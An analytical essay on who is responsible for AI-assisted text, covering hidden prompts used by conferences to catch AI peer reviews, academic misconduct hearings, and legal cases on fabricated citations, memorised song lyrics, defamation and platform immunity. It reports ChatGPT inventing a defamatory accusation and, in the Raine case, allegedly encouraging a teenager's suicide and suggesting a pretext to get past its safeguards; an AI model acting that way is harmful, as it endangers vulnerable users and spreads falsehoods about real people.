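When the NeurIPS conference also hid prompts in papers, several reviewers complained publicly. The computer scientist Sören Auer, quoted in The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), called the practice "a trap that presumes bad faith" and said it damages the trust peer review depends on. A researcher quoted in Nature's *Major conference catches illicit AI use* predicted that ICML's penalties would demotivate reviewers and push them towards policies that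 allow AI.

If reviewers who want to use AI move to a policy that permits it, that seems reasonable, provided enough reviewers remain for authors who don't want AI used in their reviews. The trust objection has some merit, but ICML's reviewers had agreed to the ban, and authors who had asked for human reviews were relying on it.

The penalty is harder to defend. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* warns that if an author neglects their reviewing duties, the conference may reject every paper they co-wrote, regardless of merit. This gives reviewers a strong reason to review responsibly, but it also punishes co-authors who had no way of checking the offending review. One flagged review was enough to get a paper rejected. ICML could instead have barred the reviewer from submitting the following year, which would have spared most of the co-authors.

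### Comparing the safeguards

| Case | Chance to answer the evidence | Review of the decision | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adelphi | Written objections; no adviser | Same officer decided the appeal | Workshop |
| Michigan (as alleged) | Documents from the student and her clinicians | Appeal paused, penalties kept | Probation, reflective essay |
| Minnesota | Full hearing with an advocate | State appeals court | Expulsion |
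| ICML | None described before rejection | None described | Rejection of the reviewer's papers |

ICML had the strongest evidence but offered the least due process. A hearing matters less when an accidental match is so unlikely, but it could still reveal an innocent explanation the organisers hadn't thought of, such as a colleague having drafted the review.

A meeting with a student suspected of misusing AI needs to cover how they wrote the work. In *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which handles student complaints in England and Wales, describes a case where this didn't happen. After Turnitin flagged an international student's coursework, the university held an oral exam, decided that the student didn't understand the work well enough and gave it a zero. It hadn't shared its evidence beforehand, and the examiners asked about the subject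 but didn't give the student a chance to explain how they had written the assignment. The student said that a long delay had affected their memory, and that they had used Grammarly because they thought the rules allowed it. The OIA upheld the complaint and recommended that the university offer to reconsider the case from the start.

The right standard of proof depends on the penalty. Let p be the probability that the student broke the rule, I the harm of punishing an innocent student and M the harm of letting a real violation go. Punishing does less harm on average if

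(1 − p) × I < p × M, or p > I / (I + M)

If wrongly punishing someone is as bad as wrongly clearing them, the threshold for punishment is 50%, the standard in Adelphi's code. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold rises to 90%. The lower threshold might be justified when the penalty is a short workshop, but only if the finding doesn't count towards a later expulsion. Minnesota's panel ended a student's doctoral career under a "more likely than not" standard. Its members may have been far more than 51% sure, but the standard didn't require them to be. The Dutch courts required proof beyond reasonable doubt for a finding of fraud.

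Penalties should also distinguish between using AI and lying about it. ICLR, another machine learning conference, allows authors and reviewers to use language models but requires them to disclose it and forbids false claims whether or not AI produced them. Williams (2026) reports in *Dartmouth provost resigns after AI detector flags his writing* that Dartmouth College's provost resigned in October 2026 after a faculty committee found that AI had meaningfully altered his writing and that he hadn't been forthcoming about it. A detector could support the first finding, but the second depended on what he knew and what he had told people.

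A panel has to be careful with that second kind of finding, because an innocent student will also deny using AI. If the panel wrongly decides that the student used it, it also treats the truthful denial as a lie and punishes the student more harshly than someone who cheated and confessed.

### Assessments that don't need attribution

Missed violations do harm too. Jim Samuel, who researches AI at Rutgers University, told Newsday that it would be "very counterproductive" if students learned they could get top grades with AI and face no consequences. Honest students then compete with machine-written essays, and employers can infer less from a degree about what its holder can do. Stricter enforcement reduces this harm, but unless the evidence improves, it also punishes more innocent people.

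Universities can avoid much of the trade-off by changing the assessment. James Brusseau, a philosopher at Pace University, told Newsday that some professors have students write in class with pencil and paper. He added that an AI tool can now assess spoken answers in an oral exam and ask for more detail. Supervision lets a university decide a case by what somebody saw, without having to work out where a text came from. In the University of Waterloo's *Summary of Discipline Cases*, for example, a student caught looking at ChatGPT on a phone during a quiz got a zero and lost another 5% of the course grade.

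Oral exams work best when everyone takes one soon after the assignment as part of the grade. If only suspects take them, they become interrogations, and by then an honest student may have forgotten the details. Oral exams also disadvantage some students. Doe's complaint describes difficulty with live questioning, and in another OIA case, an autistic student with anxiety and a recent bereavement couldn't attend a disciplinary panel and sent notes and plans instead. These students may need extra time, questions in advance or a supervised written alternative.

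Supervised exams can't replace a thesis or a peer review, which take weeks and require outside reading. For these, an institution can grade or penalise the fault itself. A thesis that cites nonexistent rulings can fail for that reason, whoever invented them. ICML already holds reviewers responsible for hallucinated content under both policies, and low-quality reviews can bring penalties even if no model was involved.

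## Legal liability for co-written text

The legal importance of who introduced a violation depends on what the claimant has to prove. A lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for every citation in it, so it barely matters whether the lawyer or the AI introduced a false one. In a copyright case, the court has to identify who made the copy, and the user's prompt can decide the outcome.

### False quotations in a court brief

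*Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (Edmon, 2025) is a California appeals court opinion in an otherwise ordinary employment case. In the appellant's opening brief, 21 of the 23 quotations from earlier cases were fake. Her lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, said he had written the first drafts himself, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT and run them through other AI tools to check for errors. He hadn't read the enhanced briefs before filing them.

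If that is true, the AI probably volunteered the false quotations, since a request to improve a brief doesn't call for invented ones. The court didn't need to find out, because lawyers have to read the cases they cite, whoever or whatever suggested them, and anyone who looked these up would have seen that the quotations weren't there. The court compared AI text to a draft by a law clerk or intern, which a competent lawyer would also check. Mostafavi said he hadn't known that AI could invent cases, but this didn't excuse him, because California lawyers are expected to keep up with the risks of the technology they use.

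The court believed that Mostafavi hadn't meant to deceive anyone. For that reason and because he showed remorse, it imposed what it called a "conservative" sanction of $10,000. It also sent the opinion to the State Bar. A lawyer who had made up the quotations himself would probably not have received the same leniency. Mostafavi's original drafts could have provided a check on his account, because if the quotations weren't in them, one of the AI tools probably added them.

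The court could have dismissed the whole appeal over the false citations, but nothing suggested that the client knew about them, so it decided the case on its merits and ruled against her. The other side's lawyers received none of the $10,000, partly because they apparently hadn't noticed the false citations until the court pointed them out.

### Song lyrics from simple prompts

In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German music rights society sued over the lyrics of nine songs. When a user asked for the chorus of "36 Grad", ChatGPT had returned all 25 words correctly, but it invented a first verse when the user asked for that too. According to a summary by the accounting firm PwC, OpenAI argued that its chatbot produces text only in response to prompts, so the user makes the copy.

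The Munich Regional Court rejected this in November 2025. OpenAI had chosen the training data and trained the models in a way that led them to memorise the lyrics, while the prompts were simple and supplied none of the words. The court held that users weren't responsible for the copy merely because they triggered the output, but it left open the possibility that a user who provoked an output might be. It also found OpenAI at least negligent, because researchers had shown in 2021 that its models could memorise training data. OpenAI's appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

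The copying arguably depended on both the user's request and the model's memorisation of the lyrics. A neutral request, such as one for a song recommendation, would probably not have produced the lyrics, and neither would a model that hadn't memorised them. The court still held the operator alone liable because it based liability on control over the content, and a user who names a song has little control over the words a model has stored.

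The same court went further in July 2026, in a case against the music generator Suno. GEMA's staff and lawyers had entered each song's original lyrics, its title and a general style, but nothing about melody, harmony or rhythm. Suno argued that the recordings came mainly from these prompts, according to the law firm CMS. GEMA had entered the same prompt up to 176 times per song and submitted the clearest example of copying. In a passage on how US copyright law would treat the recordings, the court decided that this wasn't provocation, because GEMA had never changed the prompts to steer the music towards the originals (LG München I, 2026).

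That is a good reason to think that the model determined the melody, but the clearest of many attempts says little about how often copying happens. Suno makes two recordings per prompt, so 176 prompts give 352 recordings. If 1% of recordings were close copies (an **invented** rate), the chance of getting at least one would be

1 − 0.99^352 ≈ 97%

The same calculation gives 8% for the song that took only four prompts. GEMA claimed that its other attempts had also produced infringing music. A court that needed the rate, for instance to estimate damages, would have to examine all the recordings.

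The EU's highest court is considering a related question about news articles. A Hungarian court asked it whether a chatbot's provider is responsible for a copy when the user's prompt matches or refers to an article and the reply displays part of it. Advocate General Szpunar advised the court on 3 November (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). His opinion deals mainly with articles that Google's Gemini retrieves to answer a question, and less with ones a model has memorised. Gemini's use of retrieved articles may breach copyright rules, according to Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach copyright rules* (2026). The opinion isn't binding, and the court had not yet ruled when he delivered it.

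### Did The New York Times provoke the copying?

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and attached 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing passages from its articles. In February 2024, OpenAI told the court that the Times had "paid someone to hack" its products. OpenAI said it had taken tens of thousands of attempts to produce the examples, using deceptive prompts that included parts of the articles. The Times replied that it had simply used the products to look for evidence of copying.

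Both could be partly right, because the examples can be used to prove two different things. Suppose a prompt contains the first few sentences of an article and the model continues it word for word for several paragraphs. If the model had no access to the web, it must have memorised those paragraphs. This is good evidence about its training, however artificial the prompt, but poor evidence that ordinary readers get Times articles from ChatGPT, since few people would type in the start of an article to read the rest.

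The prompts also fall between the Munich court's two categories. They supply more of the text than a question about a chorus does, but the model still determines what comes next.

Ordinary conversations are better evidence of what users typically receive. In late 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, which the news publishers wanted partly to answer the accusation that they had manufactured their evidence. If a random sample of that size contained no copied articles, the actual rate would probably be below 3 in 20 million. The publishers would also need the rate among conversations that ask about news, because most conversations don't, and the overall rate could therefore understate the problem.

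OpenAI might still be liable even if it shows that users make the copies. In April 2025 the trial judge allowed the Times to pursue a claim of contributory infringement. On that theory, users infringe copyright directly, and OpenAI is liable for knowingly contributing. The Munich court instead treated the operator as the direct infringer.

### An accusation with one reader

In 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist who covered gun rights, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation. When he pasted in parts of the complaint, ChatGPT summarised them accurately. He then gave it a link to the complaint, and ChatGPT replied that it couldn't open links. When he tried again, it described an invented lawsuit accusing Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from the foundation. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

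In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, partly because a statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader would take it as fact. ChatGPT had told Riehl that it couldn't read the link and that the lawsuit was more recent than its training data. OpenAI also warned users generally that ChatGPT could be wrong. Riehl had access to the real complaint, found within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and never published it.

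The AI made the accusation even though Riehl hadn't asked it to accuse anyone. His prompts mattered to the court mainly because they showed what he, the only reader, had reason to believe. The same accusation could be defamatory if the AI made it in reply to an ordinary question and gave no specific warning. If Riehl had copied it into an article, his readers wouldn't have seen the warnings, and he would have been the obvious person to sue.

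The court had other reasons for ruling against Walters that didn't depend on what Riehl believed. Walters hadn't shown what a reasonable developer would have done differently, and the court refused to hold that releasing a model that sometimes makes mistakes is negligent in itself. As a public figure, he also had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk, but he had no evidence of either. He conceded he had suffered no actual damages. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that a general disclaimer is enough to defeat a stronger claim.

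### Material contribution and platform immunity

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A service loses this protection for content that it helped to create or develop, even in part. Courts often decide this by asking whether the service made a "material contribution" to what makes the content unlawful, which requires more than making the content visible. This is closer than most legal rules to a test of who introduced the violation.

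Two housing cases from 2008 show how a website's immunity can depend on its part in creating the content. A federal appeals court protected Craigslist from a lawsuit over users' discriminatory adverts, some of which said "No children", because Craigslist had only hosted them. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, another appeals court held that a site wasn't immune for requiring users to answer questions about their sex, sexual orientation and children, and then matching people by their answers. The site was immune for a free-text box in which users could write what they liked.

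The court in the Roommates.com case also considered editing. A site that corrects a user's spelling keeps its immunity, but one that deletes "not" from "did not steal the artwork" loses it, because the edit creates the libel. Applied to the landlord's advert, with the listing site operating the model, the test might give these results:

| Version | What the site's model did | Material contribution by the site? |
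|---|---|---|
| A | Changed "no kids" to "No children" | Probably not, because the landlord supplied the exclusion |
| B | Added "No children" | Probably, because nobody else supplied it |
| C | Turned "quiet professionals" into "not suitable for children" | Probably, because it made a vague preference an explicit exclusion |

Losing immunity doesn't make a site liable. In 2012 the same appeals court held that the Fair Housing Act doesn't cover the choice of a roommate, so Roommates.com won in the end.

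Lawyers disagree about whether Section 230 can protect AI output. Supporters of protection argue that a model automatically rearranges information from its users and its training data, as a search engine does. In 2016 a federal appeals court protected Google over a search result that misleadingly placed a man's name next to a reference to a child indecency case. Opponents argue that a search result quotes text from an existing page, while a model composes new sentences, so its operator is at least partly responsible for creating them. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, say that it doesn't cover generative AI. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023.

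Whether Section 230 immunity applies may depend on the output. The argument for immunity is strongest when a model only tidies up a user's words, as in version A. It is much weaker for the accusation against Walters, because it is hard to name anyone else who provided the information. The Georgia court decided the Walters case without ruling on Section 230.

### Chat logs in the Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that the company had released a defective product. OpenAI denied responsibility in November. It argued that his misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm, and it invoked Section 230.

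The family cites the logs as evidence that ChatGPT went from helping their son with homework to being his closest confidant. They allege that it discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to help him write a suicide note. By their count, it mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as he did. They also say OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 messages for self-harm, which would mean the company had the information it needed to intervene.

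OpenAI uses the same conversations to argue that he had thought about suicide for years before using ChatGPT, and that the chatbot directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. The company also says he broke its terms, which require users under 18 to have a parent's permission and forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI gave the court the full transcripts under seal and said the family's excerpts lacked context.

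The totals are weak evidence for either side. A message recommending a crisis line may mention suicide, so the family's 1,275 could include some of OpenAI's 100 referrals. The referrals also don't show that the other replies were safe. The order of the messages is more informative, because it can show who first raised an idea, how the other responded and whether the replies became more encouraging. For example, the family alleges that ChatGPT suggested the pretext Adam used to get past its safeguards. If the full log confirms this, OpenAI will find it harder to blame him for evading the safeguards.

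The logs can't show what Adam would have done without ChatGPT. A replay test could estimate how often the model gave harmful replies to messages like his, but not how those replies affected him. Under California law, however, the family generally has to prove only that a defect or negligence was a substantial factor in the harm, not that ChatGPT was the only cause, so earlier suicidal thoughts wouldn't by themselves clear OpenAI.

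Misuse is a complete defence to a California product claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. That would be difficult to argue here. A distressed teenager confiding in a chatbot is a foreseeable use, and a company that bans a use in its terms has evidently thought of it. If the misuse was foreseeable, a jury might still reduce the damages for it. The 377 flags are relevant to foreseeability because they are evidence of what OpenAI could have known, but they don't show what caused the death.

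### Contracts that make the user responsible

OpenAI's terms are typical in placing much of the responsibility on users. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 documents that govern nine AI coding tools. Some of these documents, including the terms for ChatGPT and Claude, also cover other kinds of writing. Providers usually gave users rights in the output but made them responsible for checking that it was accurate and lawful.

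JetBrains, Cursor and Replit require users to indemnify them, which means covering their losses from certain claims. Anthropic's consumer terms limit its total liability to $100 or the amount the user paid, whichever is greater. OpenAI protects some business customers against claims over output, but not if the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features.

Treude objects that such terms treat everything an AI agent does as an extension of the user's intent. This makes sense when a person reviews each suggestion, but less sense when an agent carries out many steps with little supervision. The terms are also long legal documents that many users see only when they create an account, and may not read even then.

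A contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it. A family turned away by a listing that says "No children" never accepted the listing site's terms, so those terms can't take away its claim against the site or the landlord. They can still affect who ultimately pays. Suppose the family wins $10,000 from the site. If the site's contract includes an enforceable indemnity, the site could try to recover the money from the landlord, even in version B, where the site's own model added the exclusion. If the landlord then sued the site, a liability cap like Anthropic's might limit the landlord's recovery to $100. Courts can refuse to enforce unfair terms, especially against consumers, so neither result is certain.

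Terms and warnings can still be evidence in a case brought by someone who never agreed to them. Walters had not agreed to the warnings about mistakes that OpenAI showed Riehl during his conversation, but they helped defeat Walters's claim because they affected how a reader would understand the text.

### Treating the AI system as the infringer

Goodyear (2024) argues in *Who Is Responsible for AI Copyright Infringement?* that direct liability often suits neither the user nor the developer. He imagines Shane, a student who asks Claude for lyrics to a love song. Shane doesn't notice that the lyrics resemble Taylor Swift's "Love Story" and posts a recording that gets 100,000 views. Shane asked for a generic song, and Anthropic presumably didn't want Claude to copy Swift.

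US copyright law has dealt with machines by asking whose "volition" caused a copy, or, roughly, who pressed the button. When a viewer recorded a programme on a remote digital video recorder, a court treated the viewer as the maker of the copy. Goodyear argues that this test doesn't work for most AI output, because neither the user nor the developer chooses the particular words. He proposes that courts treat the AI system as a fictitious legal person, much as they treat corporations, and hold it directly liable.

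The system has no money, so copyright owners would recover damages from people who were secondarily liable. These would be users or developers who encouraged the infringement, and developers who knew about it and materially contributed. This copyright rule is separate from the Section 230 test. Under what Goodyear calls "notice and revision", a developer who learned of a specific problem, such as Shane's lyrics, would have to take steps to stop similar copying. He argues that making developers pay for every infringement would discourage new companies from entering the market, and wouldn't prevent much copying because developers can't fully control their models.

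The proposal gives developers a good reason to fix known faults, but it leaves the first victim in a weak position. If nobody encouraged the copying or knew about it, Swift's only claim would be against a system with no assets. Ordinary copyright law avoids this by holding direct infringers liable even if they copied by accident.

The need for a fictitious infringer is also unclear. Employers are liable for many of their employees' wrongs even when the employers aren't at fault, so comparing an AI system to an employee supports making the developer automatically liable, which Goodyear opposes. A legislature could adopt notice and revision without making the system a legal person. The Munich court held OpenAI directly liable because a developer chooses the training data and the filters, even though it can't choose each sentence. A Chinese court also held an AI provider liable in 2024, over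 images of the superhero Ultraman.

Courts couldn't adopt the idea on their own for the housing advert, because the Fair Housing Act's definition of a "person" doesn't include programs. The notice rule would still be useful, because a landlord who reports "No children" in a draft gives the site a specific fault to fix. The site would then have little excuse if its model kept adding the phrase to other people's adverts.
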